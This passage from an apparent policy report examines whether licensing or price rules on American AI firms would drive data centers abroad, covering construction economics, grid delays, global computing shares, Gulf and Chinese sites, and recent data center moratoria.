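Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of capital spending on a current AI data center, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. This equipment costs about the same everywhere, so a country can offer a discount only on the other 20 percent. If it could build that part for a quarter less, the owner would save 5 percent of capital spending. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States but ranks lower because its projects take longer.

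*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) breaks down the cost of a rack, the cabinet that holds the chips. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's processors takes up less than a square meter and costs about $3 million. Including its share of the rest of the data center, the total is $4.5 million. The building accounts for $240,000 of that, or 5 percent.

Land costs even less. A 100-megawatt site needs at most about 250 acres, which would cost $61 million at the average American price for data center land, $244,000 an acre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this is about 1 percent of capital spending.

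Land can matter more when a site generates its own power. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate that land then adds $2.11 per watt to American construction costs relative to the global average, or $211 million for 100 megawatts of computing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues found the cost of land negligible even for solar-powered sites, but they assumed that developers could acquire it easily. Even $211 million is only about 2 percent of the life-cycle value in the Carnegie model.

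Electricity is a modest expense too. At the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a site drawing 100 megawatts nonstop spends about $66 million a year on electricity and initially earns more than $2 billion a year. They estimate that electricity takes under 5 percent of revenue in their main American scenario.

Taxes matter more, and may matter especially to some firms. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage for the reasons behind each firm's choice of sites. They concluded that Microsoft and Oracle mostly follow tax incentives and favorable regulation, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and good network connections. This is weaker evidence than a financial model, because companies and politicians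 tend to publicize a tax break more than a place in the queue for a grid connection. But it is a reason to doubt that every firm ranks locations by speed alone.

### Time to power

Time to power is the time from a data center's approval until its chips are running. For most operators, the biggest obstacle is connecting to the electricity grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected reported waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, and five to seven in the United Kingdom. The wait for the United States as a whole is one to three years, so waits can differ more between two American states than between two countries.

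Part of the delay comes from regulators and grid operators, who must study whether the network can handle a large new customer. Another part comes from shortages of equipment such as transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower voltages that customers use. The average wait for a large transformer in North America is now more than two years, up from one year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

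Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity at the site, which is called behind-the-meter power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site with its own gas generators can start in 18 months, compared with 30 months for one that waits for the grid. They write that American timelines would look more like Germany's without this option.

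On-site gas power usually costs more than grid power and is hard to scale up to the gigawatts that the largest planned sites need. GE Vernova, one of the biggest gas turbine manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Newkirk and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions about gas than those in the Carnegie model. They assume that a gas plant takes about four years to build, including the wait for turbines, while solar panels with batteries take two.

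Newkirk and colleagues estimate that solar power with batteries costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour at one site in West Texas, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. When they include the value lost while chips sit idle, solar with batteries is the cheapest of their options in 85 percent of American locations, or about 55 percent if gas plants take only three years. They disagree with the Carnegie model about which source of power is quickest, but in both analyses, speed matters more than the price of energy.

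Officials in the UAE can speed up a grid connection by directing state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments.

Grid delays could push data centers out of the United States without any new rule for AI firms. Qu and colleagues modeled the best locations for data centers that would otherwise still be waiting for a grid connection in 2030. In their model, 45 to 47 percent of the capacity that moved came from the United States. Canada received 47 percent of all the relocated capacity if demand grew slowly and 29 percent if it grew fast, and much of the rest went to the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. The relocated capacity is much smaller than total American capacity. The results also show where a planner would build to minimize costs and delays,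 and companies may choose differently.

### How far to trust the ranking

Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mainly on public data, but companies keep much of the relevant information private. They have moderate to high confidence in their American timelines, which are based on 20 large projects, and moderate to low confidence in the others. Their estimate for grid-connected sites in India is based mostly on two projects by one company.

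A more serious weakness is that the model assumes the same revenue in every country. The paper's check of Amazon's and Google's computing prices found most of the countries within a 10 percent band, with South Korea 23 percent higher. But in the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, which is more than the gap between the UAE and the United States. Ordinary price differences could therefore reorder the top five. The estimated costs of delay within one country don't depend on this assumption, so they are more reliable than the ranking.

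Because the model discounts by whole years, the cost of a delay does not rise in proportion to its length. A six-month delay costs $353 million, and a twelve-month delay costs $543 million.

A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train frontier models. The largest cluster in March 2026 drew about one gigawatt, ten times as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances are similar at that size because most costs rise in proportion to computing capacity. That assumption is reasonable for chips and buildings but less so for power, because on-site gas is harder to use at that scale.

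The model has no variable for the oversight of AI firms, so anyone using it to study oversight has to translate each rule into something it does include, such as a delay or a loss of revenue.

### A licensing review that delays the site

If a federal agency had to license every large AI data center before its chips could run, and the review added three months, an American site would lose $178 million. The UAE's lead would grow from 3.5 to about 5.4 percent. A site in Finland, Canada or India would overtake the American one only if it were already within 1.8 percent of it in value.

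If the review added twelve months, the loss would be $543 million and the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. An American site would still be worth more than an Emirati one during a prolonged war in the Gulf.

This example assumes that the review adds to construction time. If the agency reviewed the project during construction, a one-year review might add nothing to a two-year project. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that land permits already proceed alongside planning. A review that began after the chips arrived would be much more expensive than the model implies, because a one-year wait would use up a quarter of their four-year working life.

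The license would also have to apply to the data center. A law like the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, doesn't by itself keep any chips idle, because the owner can use them for other work or rent them out.

A government could also make a licence worth having, much as in the old utility bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose faster approval for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. They argue that governments able to shorten the wait can ask for a lot in return. In their model, an American site that started nine months sooner would overtake the Emirati one. A licence that took three months to obtain but brought power a year earlier would save the same nine months.

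### A price rule that cuts revenue

A rule on prices could cost more than a slow review. If a 5 percent fall in revenue lowers the site's value by as much as a 5 percent rise increases it, a rule that cut revenue by 5 percent would lower that value by 8.5 percent, or $850 million. That is well above the cost of a year's delay and close to the cost of an 18-month delay.

The loss is larger than 5 percent because costs stay the same when prices fall. For example, a business with $100 of revenue and $41 of costs earns $59. If its revenue falls to $95, it earns $54, which is 8.5 percent less.

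Whether the owner could avoid the loss by building abroad depends on how Congress wrote the rule. The values below are in billions of dollars and assume that all customers are American.

| Price rule | Site in the United States | Site in the UAE | Gain from building in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.35 | 0.35 |
| Covers American customers, wherever the site is | 9.15 | 9.47 | 0.32 |
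| Covers only sites in the United States | 9.15 | 10.35 | 1.20 |

The effect of a 5 percent cut on where data centers are built would depend on what the rule covered. If it applied to service for American customers, wherever the data center was, it would hurt the American and UAE sites about equally, and the gain from building in the UAE would hardly change. If it covered only American sites, the gain from going abroad would more than triple, and the model's figures imply that the United States would rank sixth or lower.

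These numbers apply to a rule on cloud providers, because revenue in the financial model is the rent customers pay for chips. A cap on what a developer charges for access to its AI model would first reduce the developer's profit. It would affect the data center only if the developer then paid less for computing, and while chips are scarce, another customer might rent them at the old price.

A full utility-style price ceiling could also cut revenue by much more than 5 percent. At the Carnegie model's rents, a rack of 72 processors brings in about $4.4 million in its first year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the yearly cost of operating such a rack at $190,000. The classic utility formula would let the owner collect about $1.7 million before taxes, or about 60 percent less, if the $4.5 million investment were written off over four years and the allowed return were 9 percent.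 The gap would narrow as market rents fell, but at first a ceiling that covered only American sites would outweigh every difference between countries in the model.

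## Where frontier AI is built today and who could host more

Price ceilings or slow licensing in the United States could push AI development abroad only if other countries had the capacity to host it. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. China is second with 10 to 15 percent, depending on the counting method.

### How analysts count AI computing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed individual machines, added up their performance, and found about 75 percent of the total in the United States and 15 percent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, had very little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, attributes this largely to the rise of big technology companies, most of which are American. Companies owned 40 percent of AI computing in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025.

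Such a list can include only machines that people outside the company know about. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its systems.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a newer method, tracking chips through customs records and production figures. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The 75 and 72 percent figures come from different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence that computing has begun to leave the United States. Smuggling also distorts customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

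Some rankings of AI computing power include data centers that have not been built. Voronoi (2025), a website for data graphics, put the UAE second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the UAE's figure must consist mostly of planned capacity.

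National totals are also a rough guide to frontier development, because frontier developers use less than half of all AI computing. Epoch's best guess is that even at Google, the DeepMind laboratory uses slightly under half of the company's chips. Chips in one country may also be used by firms from another. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese firms get about a fifth of their computing by renting it in other countries. The biggest individual sites are a better guide to where firms can train frontier models.

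### The largest American sites

In late November 2026, the five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI knew of were all in the United States. Epoch estimates what each site contains from satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes works out electricity use from the outdoor cooling equipment. Its list of 99 sites is incomplete, but a foreign site as large as those five would be hard to miss.

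The table gives Epoch's figures for the three largest sites and for two foreign sites discussed below. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, and a site's total power is 20 to 50 percent higher.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
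| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | Not known | 170 | 81,000 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Probably G42 | OpenAI | 0 (under construction) | 0 |

Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in Memphis in February 2025 and had the first chips running by October. It did this by generating its own power. The site relies on gas turbines and batteries and takes nothing from the grid, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. The company put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If so, this was regulatory arbitrage between neighboring states, though the data center stayed in Tennessee. A federal rule would prevent this kind of arbitrage because it would apply in both states.

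Power also shaped the Abilene site, which the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI. The site uses on-site gas and a grid with local wind power, and its first phase was running within 13 months. Abilene is one of seven American sites in Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. At least three of the seven will have their own gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to build the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the neighboring 900-megawatt site, which suggests that when one American developer gives up a site with power, another is ready to take it.

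Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024 and had seven buildings running by June 2025. It uses its own Trainium2 chips there and cools them with outside air, so the site doesn't need a separate cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that the site will nearly double its power by March 2028. Such a large investment in one place will be harder to move than a project that is still only planned.

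### Europe, Malaysia and Latin America

The major AI data centers that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less combined computing power than New Carlisle, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In June 2025, as the first Nvidia chips arrived in Abilene, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" program, but a year later nobody had started building one.

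The EU has the AI Act and very little computing, which opponents of strict rules could cite as a warning. But Britain and Japan, which are outside the EU, also have little computing, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI site operating in Australia or South Korea. Some developers have reportedly given up on Germany's congested grid and gone to Belgium. The AI Act can't explain that move because it applies equally in both countries.

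Malaysia hosts large data centers, including two near Johor Bahru that belong to the operator DayOne. Chinese developers rent most of their foreign computing in Southeast Asia, since American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. This is the clearest existing case of frontier developers going abroad because of a rule, though they moved only part of their computing and kept their staff and headquarters at home. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the computing that China can use to train its most advanced models.

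The case shows that training can move abroad when a rule is severe enough. It is weaker evidence that utility-style oversight would have the same effect. Chinese firms can't legally buy those chips at home, whereas an American developer under a licence or a price ceiling could still build in the United States. Renting abroad has also left Chinese developers exposed to American law. In November the Commerce Department began to require licences for supplying chips to foreign data centers that rent substantial computing to Chinese firms.

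The New Republic describes Latin America as a place where American companies might build data centers that voters at home don't want. Land there is cheap, renewable sources supply more than half of the electricity, and several new governments favor deregulation. Mexico is also close enough to serve American users quickly.

The investments so far are small by frontier standards. Google announced a data center in Uruguay worth about $850 million, and the operator CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in the Mexican region of Querétaro. By comparison, New Carlisle has cost about $39 billion. The emphasis on quick responses suggests many of these sites will serve users rather than train models. Data centers may also face opposition abroad. Residents of Querétaro already link them to blackouts and water restrictions, although it is unclear how much of the problem is due to data centers and how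 much to old infrastructure.

### Countries that advertise light rules

Light rules alone do not seem to be enough to attract frontier AI development, since the Persian Gulf appears to have little of it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE offered technology companies cheap energy, government money and a deregulated business environment, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with both countries to build frontier AI data centers.

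The most advanced project is Stargate UAE, part of a campus in Abu Dhabi planned to reach five gigawatts. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts expected to be running in 2026. On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the cluster as under construction, with no computing in operation. Epoch expected the first 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028, but its latest satellite image was a year old. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported that an executive of the builder, Khazna, said in August that the company would hand over capacity to customers in 2026.

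The first phase would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's present computing power. At a full gigawatt, the site would have about two million H100-equivalents, more than any site has today and enough to train frontier models if OpenAI chose to do so. Emirati officials have emphasized inference instead. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the UAE's ambassador to Washington says the campus could serve roughly half the world's population.

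Saudi Arabia has moved money from Neom, its planned $500 billion city, into AI infrastructure. In November, UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the region's large data centers mainly as plans. In Argentina, another country that courts AI firms with light regulation, OpenAI and Sur Energy announced a large data center in October 2025 based on a letter of intent, which doesn't oblige anyone to build it.

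None of the three countries has a site among Epoch's five largest. The UAE has buildings and a first delivery of chips, but it had no frontier training site in operation in late November. Stargate UAE is also a poor example of escape from American oversight, because OpenAI planned it in close coordination with the American government, when no utility-style regime existed.

### The attacks on Gulf data centers

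In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The strikes also cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In April the Guard threatened technology infrastructure in the region in a video that showed Stargate UAE.

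Insurers quickly raised the price of war coverage in the Gulf nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage, according to an estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that price, fully insuring the first phase of Stargate UAE, which Epoch expects to cost $7.6 billion, would cost $380 million. The Carnegie model's war scenarios assume premiums of at most a fifth of that rate, so they would understate insurance costs if such prices lasted. But prices at the height of a war may not last. Khazna also says that its existing data centers kept running and that construction in Abu Dhabi continued without delivery delays.

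Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes four risks. The sites could be physically attacked. Spies or employees could steal model weights or sabotage the equipment. A host government could use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Finally, if much of American AI came to depend on foreign sites, the host countries could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might have to help defend the sites.

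Brookings considers these risks particularly serious for sites that develop frontier models, although a site that only runs models for users also needs a copy of the weights. It asks which work can safely go to which countries, and does not conclude that American firms should keep all frontier computing at home. For a firm considering a move, some of these risks are ordinary costs, such as insurance and reinforced buildings. Others fall mostly on the United States, which gives the government a reason to object even when the firm is willing to go.

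### Who pays for the build-out

American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, some of it abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites a higher Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for the five companies above, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

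Developers without a hyperscaler's profits depend on investors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its base offering of about $81 billion was the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported that month in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about twice the cost of New Carlisle. A developer that wanted to leave the United States would need to raise similar sums abroad or persuade American investors to pay for the move.

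American firms can still spend their capital on data centers abroad, as Amazon did in Bahrain. But the ownership figures suggest that few foreign companies could replace a hyperscaler that chose not to build in a country, so countries that want frontier sites mostly have to attract the same handful of American firms.

The Gulf states are the main exception because they can pay for sites themselves. The UAE has set up MGX, a $100 billion investment company for AI. The UAE's ambassador says the country has committed $1.4 trillion over ten years to its partnership with the United States, covering energy and manufacturing as well as AI. Spread evenly, that is $140 billion a year, or about a fifth of what the largest American technology companies are spending on AI computing in 2026. Much of the Gulf's money goes to American sites. For example, the Stargate UAE agreement includes Emirati investment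 in Stargate's American data centers. Gulf funds therefore make it easier to build both abroad and in the United States.

How much AI development moves abroad depends partly on who owns the machines. When Amazon builds a data center in Bahrain, the machines are abroad, but Amazon still decides what runs on them. Stargate UAE is less clear because the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI uses. OpenAI would keep control of its models but have less control over the machines than Amazon has over its own.

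### Why the top-ranked country hosts so little

The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie model of where a data center would be worth most, but the United States has most of the computing power. This is partly because the model estimates the value of a new site, while counts of computing power add up chips delivered over several years. Even if real, a 3.5 percent advantage on new sites would take a long time to show up in those totals.

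The supply of chips is probably more important. The model assumes that the owner can get chips, but the UAE needs American permission to get them. Reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the Emirati site. In December 2025, Abilene had about that many chips running on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, a year's allowance would fill about two of the model's 100-megawatt sites, or somewhat more with newer chips that draw more power.

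American developers have also built much faster than the typical timelines in the model. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to working chips in about eight months. Work on the land for Stargate UAE began in June 2025, and more than 17 months later the site was not yet running. Epoch reports that a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late. The war is another reason for firms to hesitate.

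These obstacles could shrink. If the United States allowed many more chip exports to the UAE and the Gulf stayed peaceful, the UAE could host much more than it does now. Its small role today is therefore weak evidence that frontier training could never happen there.

### How close Chinese developers are

The strongest foreign rivals of American developers are Chinese. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. Heffernan reports a similar October estimate of about 6.5 months from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

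The institute also estimated that American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training, which by itself should give them a lead of around 13 months. It attributes the smaller gap to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. China's government rejects American accusations that Chinese companies do this improperly. If the institute is right, China's progress depends partly on American progress, so a rule that slowed American developers would also slow their Chinese rivals somewhat, which would reduce leakage.

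China's main shortage is of chips, since it could supply electricity for much larger data centers than it can fill. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch put this at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power in early November, and Colossus 2 has since grown enough to lower the figure to between 5 and 6 percent. Horinger also gets only about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. Epoch inferred Horinger's power use from its cooling equipment and compared the result with the capacity of its substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

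Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch calculates that its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei also can't meet demand inside China, and its chairman, Eric Xu, says in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that it therefore has no plan for a full expansion abroad. A country that wanted to host frontier training without American chips would have almost nowhere to buy alternatives.

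The shortage limits how much training China could add if American developers slowed down, but it does much less to stop customers from switching to Chinese models. Lohn argues that Chinese companies compete mainly for reach, by giving away models that are good enough for many uses. Major American companies already run these models on their own servers, which keeps sensitive data away from outside AI firms. If a rule made American models more expensive, some customers could switch to Chinese ones without moving any computing out of the United States.

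## What happened when governments restricted computing facilities

Some governments have stopped or capped the construction of computing facilities at short notice. These cases are better evidence of how firms would respond to a new rule than counts of data centers, which only show where firms build now. Economists call such cases natural experiments. Because most other conditions stay the same when the rule changes, comparing what happened before and after gives some idea of the rule's effect.

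These restrictions applied to buildings, machines and power connections rather than to AI developers, so they are only an indirect test of utility-style oversight. Most also left nearby places in the same country unrestricted. A firm that cannot get a permit in New York can apply in Pennsylvania and remain an American company under the same federal rules, but a federal licensing law would apply in both states.

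| Restriction | Date | What moved, and where | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: no new environmental permits above 50 megawatts | July 2026, for one year | No documented move | Too early to tell |
| Texas: pauses on grid approvals and environmental permits | August and September 2026 | No documented move abroad | Permits resumed after eight weeks |
| Dublin: almost no new grid connections | From late 2021 | Growth continued at sites with existing connections | Not applicable |
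| Amsterdam: no new data centers | July 2019, for about a year | No clear move abroad | Not applicable |
| Singapore: no new data centers | 2019 to early 2022 | New construction, largely to Johor in Malaysia | About three years |
| China: ban on Bitcoin mining | May and June 2021 | Machines, to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere | Two to six months |

### New York's moratorium

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on new data centers. For one year, the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for data centers that would draw more than 50 megawatts. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Hochul chose the narrower order, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. Projects that already had approval can go ahead.

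New York had little operating data center capacity to lose from its moratorium. Cleanview counted nine operating facilities in the state with a combined capacity of 205 megawatts (Getlen, 2026, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*), compared with 17,378 megawatts in Virginia and 7,036 in Texas. Developers planned another 9,797 megawatts in New York, about a tenth of what they planned in Texas.

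The lawyers Getlen interviewed a week after the order expected New York's projects to go to other states, and none mentioned another country. One also expected some developers to stay and avoid the order by shrinking their buildings to 49 megawatts, just as New York landlords keep apartment projects to 99 units to avoid a wage requirement.

### The two pauses in Texas

Texas is a much more important case because it has about a quarter of the data center capacity that developers plan to build in the United States. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid. The same day, ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid, stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. Smaller sites and sites with their own power plants could proceed (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*,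 2026).

Abbott closed part of that gap on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT finished its audit. Developers that want to burn gas on site usually need an air permit, so the order affected many projects that had planned to bypass the grid. But the state's pauses were less strict in practice than they sounded. Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

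The permit pause ended by November 16, eight weeks after it began. The grid pause may still be in force. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign as of November 28 that ERCOT had lifted it. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the state's utility commission on December 17. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a new moratorium.

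At least one large developer waited out the pause. Soon after permits resumed, the agency issued one to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But eight weeks is too short to test whether developers would leave, since even a three-month delay lowers an American site's value by less than 2 percent in the Carnegie model. Hinojosa's moratorium will be a much better test if it lasts a year or more.

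### Local bans

Cities and counties had also enacted more than 530 laws to ban or restrict data centers by August 2026, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, counted more than 300 local moratoria in October. Its count is lower probably because many restrictions are not moratoria. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most moratoria are temporary and give officials time to write standards.

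Some restrictions did not last long enough to push development elsewhere. Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

Other local fights did end projects. In Calvert County, Maryland, voters in the June primaries ousted three commissioners who had voted against a pause. Amazon then abandoned its plan for 2.4 million square feet of data centers beside the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant (Maryland Matters, *Amazon abandons plans for data center campus at Md.’s Calvert Cliffs*, 2026). The county had not adopted a moratorium when Amazon withdrew, so a list of projects stopped by moratoria would not include this one.

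### Why estimates of the damage differ

SemiAnalysis audited each of the American projects and found that moratoria had caused few delays. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares those 2.3 gigawatts with the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027, a share of about 6 percent. Most moratoria failed to delay projects because they covered the wrong site, applied to a permit that the developer did not need, or came too late.

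Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, by contrast, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

Both estimates can be right, because they count different things. Data Center Watch includes delays from any local opposition, while SemiAnalysis considered only moratoria. SemiAnalysis also left out the Texas permit pause, which was then still in force and affected more planned capacity than any county's ban. Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects in one total, though a six-month delay is much less serious than a cancellation. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026.

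The units also differ, and dollars are a poor measure of how much computing the country lost because the $130 billion may not include computing equipment, which makes up around 80 percent of capital spending. Amazon's New Carlisle site has cost about $39 billion for roughly a gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, $130 billion buys about 3.5 gigawatts if it includes the equipment, but corresponds to about 17 gigawatts if it doesn't.

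The counts probably differ most in how they treat projects that were never likely to happen. Pennsylvania's governor said in August that fewer than a fifth of the more than 100 projects announced in his state had applied for the permits they needed, according to Hindustan Times' *The war on data centres is a bit fake*. In Texas, developers had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, to connect 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. ERCOT excluded 302 gigawatts of requests from its first group study of large power users.

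Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) made a similar argument for SemiAnalysis in June, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. 莊's Chinese-language summary of their work, *AI數據中心泡沫破裂？*, explains that most of the stalled projects lacked financing, permits or equipment orders. A proposed ban in Maine would have affected less than five megawatts of planned capacity.

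The SemiAnalysis figure is more useful for predicting relocation, because a project without money or equipment has nothing to relocate. But it predates the midterm elections. Voters backed limits on data centers in 53 of the 54 local measures that Ballotpedia had tracked by November 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*. The insurer Allianz Trade estimates that Texas, Georgia and Ohio, whose governors-elect all supported some kind of pause, have a third of the new capacity planned before 2030. It expects some of the capacity due in 2028 to arrive later or go to friendlier states (高, 2026, *白宫欲推“本土化”，地方选举却亮红灯*).

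### Whether any American project went abroad

No American data center project is known to have moved abroad because of a moratorium. Developers have mostly moved west within the United States. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, explains in 世界新聞網's *數據中心建設受阻 科技巨頭尋求海外布局 甚至探索太空數據中心* that owners don't care much about a data center's exact location, so a firm refused by one jurisdiction can take its project to another that has no ban. He adds that firms could also build abroad, though the logistics would be harder.

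The most frequently suggested candidate for a project driven abroad is Google's plan to spend $15 billion in Malaysia. Google announced it on November 4, the day after the midterms, and Sunnucks, in *Data center diaspora*, presents it as part of a search for foreign sites in response to American opposition. The timing is weak evidence for this, because Google must have begun planning the work before the election. It had announced its first $2 billion for Malaysia in May 2024, and the new money will expand that campus and build others in 2027 and 2028, along with a reservoir and a water treatment plant. Google has also not named any American project that the Malaysian sites would replace.

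Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the elections that building in the United States would get harder and that Meta and other companies were looking at sites abroad, according to 世界新聞網's *選後AI資料中心限建壓力升高 科技巨擘找出路*. But the companies were also considering expanding existing American campuses, where residents can already see the jobs and tax revenue.

Long delays have not always led developers to move a project elsewhere. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to open a data center in New Mexico in 2026. Problems with a gas pipeline and an emissions permit pushed the planned opening back to 2029, but the project is still in New Mexico.

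This evidence would miss a gradual shift of new construction abroad. A hyperscaler plans many sites at once, so it can drop one in Maryland and enlarge another in Malaysia without anyone being able to link the two decisions. The shift would appear only in national totals, which will take a year or more to reflect decisions made in late 2026.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

European cities restricted data centers several years earlier, so more is known about the consequences. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to judge each new data center by whether its location had spare power and whether the data center could generate its own. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it would connect almost no new data centers around Dublin until 2028.

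The industry continued to grow because the restriction did not affect contracts that developers already had. Data centers used 14 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections if data centers provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. The four years of near-closure stopped many new projects around Dublin but did not reduce the amount of computing there.

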